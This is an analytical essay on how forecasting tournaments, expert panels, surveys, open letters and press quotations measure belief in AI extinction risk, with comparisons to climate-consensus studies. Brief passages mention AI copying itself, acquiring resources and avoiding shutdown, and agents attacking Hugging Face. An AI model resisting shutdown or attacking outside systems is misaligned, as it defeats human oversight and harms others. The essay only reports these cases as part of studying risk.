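Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, but this is limited evidence for siding with the superforecasters. Among the top-scoring fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in that fifth. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other.

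### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the tournament attracted experts who were already worried. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51% versus 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. Karger and colleagues warn that the experts who signed up do not represent their fields.

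The other specialists' answers support this explanation. The nuclear and biological experts had no special knowledge of AI, yet their median of 2% for extinction from it was much closer to the AI experts' figure than to the superforecasters'. The experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from other causes, and participants who thought AI more dangerous tended to think the same of pathogens and nuclear war. The groups therefore seem to differ partly in how readily they expect disaster of any kind.

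Yet the AI experts don't seem especially worried compared with ordinary machine-learning researchers. In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, conference authors gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. This may be higher than the experts' 3% only because the outcome is broader and had no deadline, and the survey may also have attracted a disproportionate number of worried researchers. Even so, the selection of worried participants can't fully explain the experts' estimate unless it affected both studies.

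Another explanation is that superforecasters didn't know enough about AI. McCluskey recalls that many suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey was unimpressed by the experts too, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

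The remaining explanation is that the groups expected similar outcomes on different timescales. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts, a sixfold gap. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a gap of little more than twofold.

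Hadshar reads the same answers as evidence that superforecasters think AI is much more dangerous if AGI arrives, because the same people had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.225% without that assumption. But the later question, as she quotes it, didn't name AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% in the tournament. Some or all of the apparent rise from 0.225% to 1% may therefore be due to the question being broader.

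### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute gave a small group enough time to test these explanations. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

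The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion. The definition excluded disempowerment of a large surviving population, which AI Impacts' question included.

The sceptics read background material by people who take the risk seriously, and they could question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", which were questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run danger. These questions could usually be answered by 2030. The sceptics worked on the project for a median of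 80 hours, and the concerned participants for a median of 31.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. However, three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned was 2.4%.

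Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments did not cause the disagreement, which seems right. Eighty hours is far more attention than most critics of the tournament could have asked for, and in follow-up surveys each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the organisers had chosen sceptics who argued well for their low forecasts, and they may be harder to persuade than a superforecaster who has never thought much about AI.

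Different expectations for the near future explained little of the disagreement either. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The one that would bring the two sides closest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while the concerned group would be reassured if there were none. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer by 2030 would narrow the gap to about 21.5 points on average, leaving about 95% of the disagreement.

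The two sides were closer on longer horizons. Over the next thousand years, the concerned gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. This question had both a later deadline and a wider range of outcomes, so it doesn't directly show which change brought the answers together. The deadline probably mattered more, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the organisers kept the 2100 deadline and asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period.

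The sceptics and the concerned group both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They differed over how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median year was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups had different starting points behind these dates. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent ones, such as humans, arrived. Neither starting point is a belief about AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussing AI hardly changed anyone's mind.

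The group labels don't reliably show who was worried. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and other sceptics objected to being placed outside the group concerned about risk. The organisers chose the 11 people on each side for their disagreement, so the project offers substantial evidence about why such people disagree but can't be used to estimate how many people hold each view.

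### Forecasts that reality has tested

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known, out of 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual result on three tests of language models and one mathematics competition.

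| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across the four results, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. This counts against low estimates of the danger that were based on the belief that AI progress was hype.

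Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all the questions, so the experts' greater accuracy on AI doesn't show that they are better forecasters. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, but only AI changed fast. Enthusiasm for their own subjects could explain both results.

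Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was also not significantly correlated with their forecasts of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. If the calculations included all 169 participants, a correlation stronger than about 0.15 in either direction would have been statistically significant, so a strong link is unlikely.

Even a strong link would have been hard to interpret, because forecasters could do well on the short-run questions by always expecting little change, and that habit could lead them to miss a catastrophe in the long run. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The institute says the rule did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that move slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

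Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. Suppose humanity survives. The superforecasters' median implied a 99.62% chance of that and the AI experts' implied 97%, so survival favours the superforecasters by a factor of only

$$\frac{1 - 0.0038}{1 - 0.03} \approx 1.03$$

If humanity survived the forecast period, a person who had found the two medians equally credible would give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being the better estimate. Extinction would be much stronger evidence for the experts' median, but nobody could use it. Forecasters can show their skill on recurring questions, but human extinction is not one of them. Their skill would have to carry over from other subjects and much shorter periods, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

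### A panel that answers every month

Forecasts from a 2022 tournament don't reflect what participants later learned from ChatGPT or the four results above. The institute therefore began a three-year panel, known as LEAP, in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as a way to map opinion among computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. Panelists answer a new set of questions roughly every month.

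Its first report also confused how likely something is with how many people believe it. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the average answer as a probability, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the predicted share of panellists and the probability are different quantities. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

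In spring 2026 the panel again forecast when AGI will arrive. The median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June. The forecasts use a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. An expert who held both median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, rather than 50%.

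In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, giving AGI by 2030 a 1% chance compared with the experts' 9%. The reversal doesn't prove that superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have, because the panels contain different people and LEAP's experts include economists, who may expect slower change than AI specialists. But it does make disagreement about timing a less plausible explanation for any remaining gap over extinction. The adversarial collaboration had already shown that people can agree that powerful AI is coming this century and still disagree by 20 percentage points about what it will do.

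The superforecasters in LEAP are now more pessimistic than the experts about less extreme harms. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. A bad train crash can kill 50 people, so a forecaster could give either estimate and hold almost any opinion about extinction.

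### The MIT study of 272 experts

The MIT AI Risk Initiative combined expert opinions differently, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and the organisers use the successive answers to find where the experts agree and disagree. Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a three-round study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. The experts came from 37 countries and from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They included risk practitioners at financial firms and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the panel assess AI risks for a living, so their views can't represent those of AI researchers in general.

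The experts judged each risk for 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if governments and companies carry on as they are, according to the authors' summary, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. If governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, five risks still exceed 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Even then, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts all 24 above 5%.

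These figures are startlingly high for a five-year period, largely because the study defined catastrophe broadly. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", such as severe damage to democracy or privacy. A stock-market crash caused by an AI system could therefore qualify without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless summarized the study as a 20% risk, within five years, that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". Readers could easily mistake that for an estimate of the risk of mass death.

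| Study | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| MIT study | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |

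The MIT figures are also hard to combine into a total. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. But the risks surely overlap, since one disaster could count under several headings. If they overlapped completely, the total would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 20%. As a rough comparison, if events of the kind LEAP describes occur at a constant rate, its experts' 62% by 2050 implies about 18% over five years for all kinds of AI risk together. The MIT panel gave about the same probability to a single risk. Its wider definition may explain this, but so may asking about dangers one by one, which could raise the total in the same way that naming loss of control seems to have raised AI Impacts' figures.

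The initiative's chart for the precautions scenario shows the experts' mean probability for each risk, so readers can't tell from it how many experts hold a given view. For example, the chart doesn't support the claim that "most experts see a more than 10% chance."

### If nobody has special knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to all of these figures, however carefully the organisers collected them. In a 2024 essay, they consider what could justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if no similar impact has ever been recorded. Extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, which leaves personal judgement. Forecasters usually earn trust in their judgement through a track record, but nobody can build one on an event that is unique,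 rare and decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts and forecasters have no special knowledge on which to base such numbers, and that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

The 2025 scoring supports much of this. It did not separate credible from less credible views of the long run, though it was the best available chance for a track record to do so. Some people who give estimates also agree. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

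Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are still useful for policy, partly because they make people accountable. A series of numerical forecasts about AI progress shows who tends to be right, whereas someone who says a disaster "might" happen can never be wrong. Hickman has an interest in the question, since she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus when she wrote this and co-wrote the report on the adversarial collaboration. Her argument is strong for AI progress, where scoring exposed errors that vaguer predictions would have hidden, but weaker for extinction, because being right about the Olympiad doesn't show that a forecaster is right about the risk of extinction by the end of the century.

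Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, objected in the comments on AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their other claim, that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a middle position, granting that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but pointing out that policymakers don't have to ask for it as a probability. He recommends other ways to express uncertainty.

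An assessment can still count opinions. "Half of these researchers gave at least a 10% chance" can be true even if every one of them was guessing, just as a pollster can report how many voters expect a recession without being able to predict one. But the guesses need to be reasonably stable, because if people would give different numbers next week, the count could change too. Quick survey answers may not be that stable, especially given the experiment in which college graduates answered very differently when asked for "1 in X" odds. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration provide some reassurance. After months of argument in the first and eight weeks in the second, most participants still held roughly the views they had started with, even if those views may be unfounded. However, these participants had volunteered to think hard about the subject, and a conference author who thinks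 about it for a few seconds may not have a settled view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully once an assessment uses the numbers for anything other than counting opinions. If officials use a group's median estimate of a 3% or 5% chance of extinction to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, they are treating the median as a measurement of the danger. The tournament gives them no way to decide between 3% and 0.38%, and a precaution that seems justified at one figure may seem excessive at the other.

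## Counting signatures, public statements and papers

Open letters are a popular way to show that experts are worried, because people can sign one without estimating a probability, and most signers give their names. Some signers are famous, while surveys and forecasting panels mostly report answers from people readers have never heard of. But a letter records only the people who agree with it, so the number of signatures can't show how common that agreement is.

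### Lists with no denominator

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Kestin and Soares later put to their Harvard audience. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the *Statement on AI Risk*, one aim was to create common knowledge of the "growing number" of experts and public figures who take the most severe risks seriously. That number can grow even while the share of the field that is worried shrinks, if the field grows faster.

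It is also unclear how many of the signers are experts. About three-fifths of the first 50 names are labelled "AI Scientists". The rest are labelled "Other Notable Figures" and include Bill Gates and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The organisers checked identities by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names are probably genuine. However, they published only names that met their own standard of prominence, so the list isn't a full count even of the people who signed.

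On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers that day, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signers, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The number probably rose 17% in five days because the letter reached more people, not because opinions changed.

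The share of employees who signed depends on which employees are counted. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so its 191 signers are less than 0.2% of its staff. If 3,000 of those employees worked on its most advanced models, and all the signers were among them, the share would be 6%. But the signers across the companies include recruiters, account executives and a labour economist as well as research scientists, so counting a narrower group of employees would also mean removing some of the signers.

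Even with an agreed denominator, a letter reveals less than a survey. Let $N$ be the size of the population, $Y$ the number who say yes and $D$ the number who say no. With no assumption about everyone else, the share who agree lies in the range

$$\frac{Y}{N} \le \text{share who agree} \le \frac{N-D}{N}$$

People can sign a letter only to agree with it, so $D$ is zero and the upper limit is always 100%. The 2023 AI Impacts survey recorded people on both sides of its 10% line, so its upper limit was about 91%. When the Center's sentence was used as a survey question instead of a letter, respondents could disagree, and the results were shares from about 40% to 93% rather than a list of names.

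### What a signature shows

If the signatures are genuine and sincere, their number is a lower bound on support for a particular text, so what it means depends on what the text commits a signer to. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance could sign the 2023 statement, because even that chance of losing everyone may well deserve as much attention as a pandemic. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people see a risk of 10% or more.

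The 2026 letter is even further from a statement about extinction. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Yet CNN titled its article *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes the letter as urging the government to coordinate a global slowdown. A reader of either article could wrongly count more than a thousand insiders as supporters of a slowdown.

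Where people work may also partly explain their support for the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes OpenAI's own endorsement of the idea. Employees therefore risked little by signing, and some may have signed to please their managers, though that can't explain the 267 who stayed anonymous. Anthropic's large share of the names could reflect more concern among its staff or more encouragement to sign.

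Adding up the signatures on several letters doesn't produce a better count, because many of the same people sign them. At least six of the first 50 people on the 2023 list also signed the 2026 letter. They include Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, who appeared on the first as Berkeley professors and on the second as vice-presidents at Google and Meta. A comparison of academic and industry signers across the two would count each of them in both groups.

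### What silence does not show

People may not sign because they disagree with the text, because they agree with it but dislike its wording, or because they have never seen it. Some can't speak freely. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Pressure can also keep skeptics quiet, since an employee who thinks the 2026 letter is alarmist has little to gain from saying so after the chief executive has signed it.

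A non-signer's position may also be more complicated than the letter allows. In July 2026, Willison noticed that Anthropic was missing from a separate letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days after that letter appeared, Anthropic published its own position. Amodei warned about misuse of such models but said the company had never advocated banning them, so it would have been wrong to count Anthropic's absence as support for a ban.

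An anonymous survey could record refusals to sign, which letters leave out. AIWI, a group that studies how AI company employees raise concerns, has invited staff of six leading developers to take one and plans to publish a report. The questions are mainly about how companies manage risks and how staff experience this, so the answers may not show how likely staff think a catastrophe is. AIWI will also need to report how many people the survey reached.

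### The numbers that drew attention in September 2026

Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 110 million views when Axios reported on it in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, and the press began to collect estimates from well-known people.

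| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | Human extinction | Within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | about 50% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI catastrophe, not further defined | None reported |
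| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |

These six numbers are not all estimates of the same thing. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people would survive, so his probability of extinction could be much lower than Hubinger's. Hubinger's figure is the only one with a deadline, and he would presumably go at least as high without it.

Other people who spoke publicly gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who worries about cyberattacks and disinformation but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills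 everyone. A 10% cut-off would probably exclude Marcus, but it is unclear whether it would include Christiano, because "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

News reports can also attribute one person's estimate to a group. The summary at the top of the *Los Angeles Times* article credits "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" with a figure of more than 10% for "this decade". In the article itself, the figure is Hubinger's alone and covers the next ten years. The summary's earlier deadline resembles Coxon's claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but Coxon's claim didn't include a probability. Hubinger had written "we really do earnestly believe", but nobody had counted how many of his colleagues shared that belief.

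No number of quotations like these can show how many researchers hold a view. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, about 390 researchers, or 26% of the 1,489 who answered the extinction question, gave a probability of at least 25%. About 730 gave one below 10%. A newspaper could quote a different researcher from either group every day for at least a year without showing which group was larger.

People who resign in protest are hard to classify too. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in the autumn of 2026 because he thought the companies weren't nearly careful enough. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes him as "not even that worried about existential risk". According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Robinson came to think he couldn't be sure that the arguments about catastrophic risks were wrong. Both accounts may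 be accurate, since a person can take an argument seriously and still worry more about something else. But two people sorting public statements might well classify him differently.

### The Palisade interviews

Nanda's and Irving's estimates come from video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the non-profit Palisade Research published in late September. SMARTmania reports that Palisade says the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade narrowed the sample further by choosing which 12 of its 22 filmed interviews to release first. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company.

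The interviews are more useful for explaining why people inside these companies worry, and why some of them stay. Nanda called his own 10% estimate "ridiculously high", but said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down and should "just slow down". The two men's estimates differ by a factor of up to five, and they also disagree about what to do.

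Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful or attract regulation that keeps out competitors. The interviewees said their fears were sincere. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind nevertheless told viewers to distrust her because a lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Her admission makes her more believable, but it can't show how many of her colleagues share her concerns.

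### How climate researchers measured agreement

Climate science also had a misleading signature count, the Oregon Petition. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed its statement that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. But millions of Americans had the qualifying degrees, so well under 1% of those eligible signed.

Four later studies tried to measure agreement properly. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Doran and Zimmerman, 2009) surveyed Earth scientists. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg and colleagues, 2010) sorted researchers by the documents they had written or signed. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook and colleagues, 2013) classified the abstracts of papers. *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen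 and colleagues, 2014) surveyed people who study the climate.

| Study | Counted | Response or exclusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | 3,146 Earth scientists | 31% of 10,257 invited | 82% call human activity a significant factor in changing temperatures; 75 of 77 climate specialists do |
| Anderegg and colleagues | 1,372 authors and signers | 908 left after dropping those with fewer than 20 climate publications | 97–98% of the most published accept that humans are the main cause |
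| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 abstracts | 66% took no position | 97% of the rest endorse human-caused warming |
| Verheggen and colleagues | 1,868 climate researchers | 29% response rate | 66% attribute more than half of recent warming to greenhouse gases |

The best-known criticism of Doran and Zimmerman is that their 97% comes from 77 people. Sampling error alone means the true share among such specialists could be as low as about 91%. Their question was also vague, because a "significant" factor might cause most of the warming or only a noticeable part of it.

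But non-response threatens their result much less than it threatens the AI surveys. If specialists who accept a human role were three times as likely to answer as those who don't, the true share would be 93% instead of 97%. The same ratio would cut AI Impacts' 38% to 17%. More generally, if a share $s$ of respondents hold a view, the true share falls to half when those who hold it are

$$r = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

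times as likely to answer as the rest. For the climate specialists $r$ is about 37, which is hard to believe. For the 51% of AI researchers who gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, it is about 1.06. A response rate that is good enough to establish near-unanimity can be useless for telling a majority from a minority.

Anderegg and colleagues used the method closest to counting signatures on open letters. They collected 903 names from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors and signers of statements that supported its conclusions, and 472 from signers of statements that opposed them, with three people in both groups. On those numbers, a third of the researchers were unconvinced, compared with only 2.5% of the 200 with the most climate publications. This method at least includes opponents, but they never asked anyone's opinion. They treated work on an IPCC report as evidence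 of agreement and left out researchers who had neither contributed to one nor signed a statement. Critics also argued that publication counts would favour the majority if its members found it easier to publish.

In Verheggen and colleagues' survey, agreement rises from 66% to 84% if we leave out respondents who said they didn't know or that the answer was unknown. The survey team had deliberately invited some known dissenters, which probably lowered agreement slightly. Among respondents with more than ten climate papers, about 90% agreed that greenhouse gases were the main cause of warming. The choice of whether to count undecided respondents also affected the result of the 2022 survey of language researchers.

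### Why the comparison with climate goes only so far

AI surveys could copy several of these practices, such as reporting undecided answers and giving results for all respondents as well as for specialists. However, it is difficult to decide who the specialists are. A climate scientist who publishes on the causes of warming is an expert on the survey question, but the people who know AI technology best often haven't studied how it could cause extinction.

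The climate surveys also asked mainly about the cause of something that was already happening. Scientists could check explanations against temperature records and physical theory, and many papers had done so. Nobody has observed extinction caused by AI, so researchers who agreed about it would be agreeing on a forecast. None of the four studies asked climate scientists a more comparable question, such as how likely warming is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their answers might vary as widely as those of AI researchers, even though nearly all of them agree about the cause of warming.

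Yes-or-no answers also don't suit questions about probability. Scientists can say yes or no to whether humans are warming the planet, and they divide into a large camp and a small one. But if every AI researcher gave AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction, a journalist could describe them all as worried or all as expecting humanity to survive.

Climate researchers could also compare questionnaires, signatures and abstracts, which all showed about 90% agreement or more among the most expert groups, so a flaw in any one method mattered less. In AI, surveys that ask for one main worry measure something different from surveys that ask for a probability, so neither kind can confirm the other.

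### Whether a count of AI papers could work

Counting papers would avoid the problem of non-response, because published papers are available whether or not their authors answer a survey. Cook and colleagues had two people rate each abstract without seeing the authors' names. The raters initially disagreed on about a third of the endorsement ratings, then resolved their disagreements, with a third person's help where necessary. Of the 3,896 abstracts they counted as endorsing human-caused warming, about three-quarters did so only by implication. The economist Richard Tol criticised the choice of papers and the quality of the ratings, though he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

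Cook and colleagues partly checked their ratings by asking authors to rate their own papers. Only 14% replied, but their ratings gave the same 97% among papers that took a position. These authors also saw a position in many papers whose abstracts had seemed neutral. An AI study could use the same check, although the response rate would matter again.

The larger obstacle is that most AI papers have no reason to mention extinction. Suppose that 9,700 of 10,000 papers take no position, 270 treat extinction as a serious risk and 30 dismiss it. Cook and colleagues' method would give 90% agreement, based on 3% of the papers. A small group who publish often might have written those 270 papers, and researchers who think the danger is imaginary seldom write papers about it. Raters also couldn't safely infer an opinion from a paper's topic, because someone who studies how to keep AI under control may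 think disaster is likely or may only want reliable software.

A search of academic journals would also miss much of the relevant work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety research has moved into companies and non-profits, which can work faster than universities. It quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on existential risk as "very fringe". Including company reports and blog posts would bring in more of the worried authors, but reviewers would then have to decide which blogs count as literature.

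A count of papers could work for a narrower question about the present, such as whether current AI systems ever try to avoid being shut down. Reviewers could collect every experiment that tested for this behavior and record how many found it and under what conditions. They would also have to look for unpublished results, because a team that finds no such behavior may not think the result worth publishing.

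## How official reports have cited the surveys

In October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, the British government published a paper on the future risks of AI. The paper cited several surveys of AI researchers on when advanced AI might arrive, but it referred to what "many experts" think, rather than to the surveys, on whether AI could destroy humanity. The international reports of 2024 and 2025 used similar wording about the risk of humanity losing control of AI.

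### A British paper that knew the surveys

The Government Office for Science based the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) on published literature and consultation with more than 50 experts. The report cites Michie's poll from the 1970s, Müller and Bostrom's survey and the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, among others. It warns that such surveys are hard to compare because their questions and definitions differ, and that small samples, poor design and selection bias can make their results unreliable.

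According to the reports, surveys from 2011 to 2022 put a 50% chance of human-level AI somewhere between 2040 and 2068. The reports note that individual answers varied a lot, but they don't state who answered each survey, how many people declined or what "human level" meant. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 28-year range comes from different definitions.

The paper cites a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for its warning about survey quality. The essay's title is a question about whether half of AI researchers really see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. The paper's discussion of existential risk leaves out results of this kind. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of those who answered the relevant question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

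The paper instead states, without a source, that "many experts consider this a risk with very low likelihood". It adds that others worry about attention moving away from more immediate risks. It refers to experts who think the danger is substantial only indirectly, by mentioning calls for governments to treat it as a global priority. A reader would probably conclude that most experts weren't worried, which the 2022 survey doesn't support.

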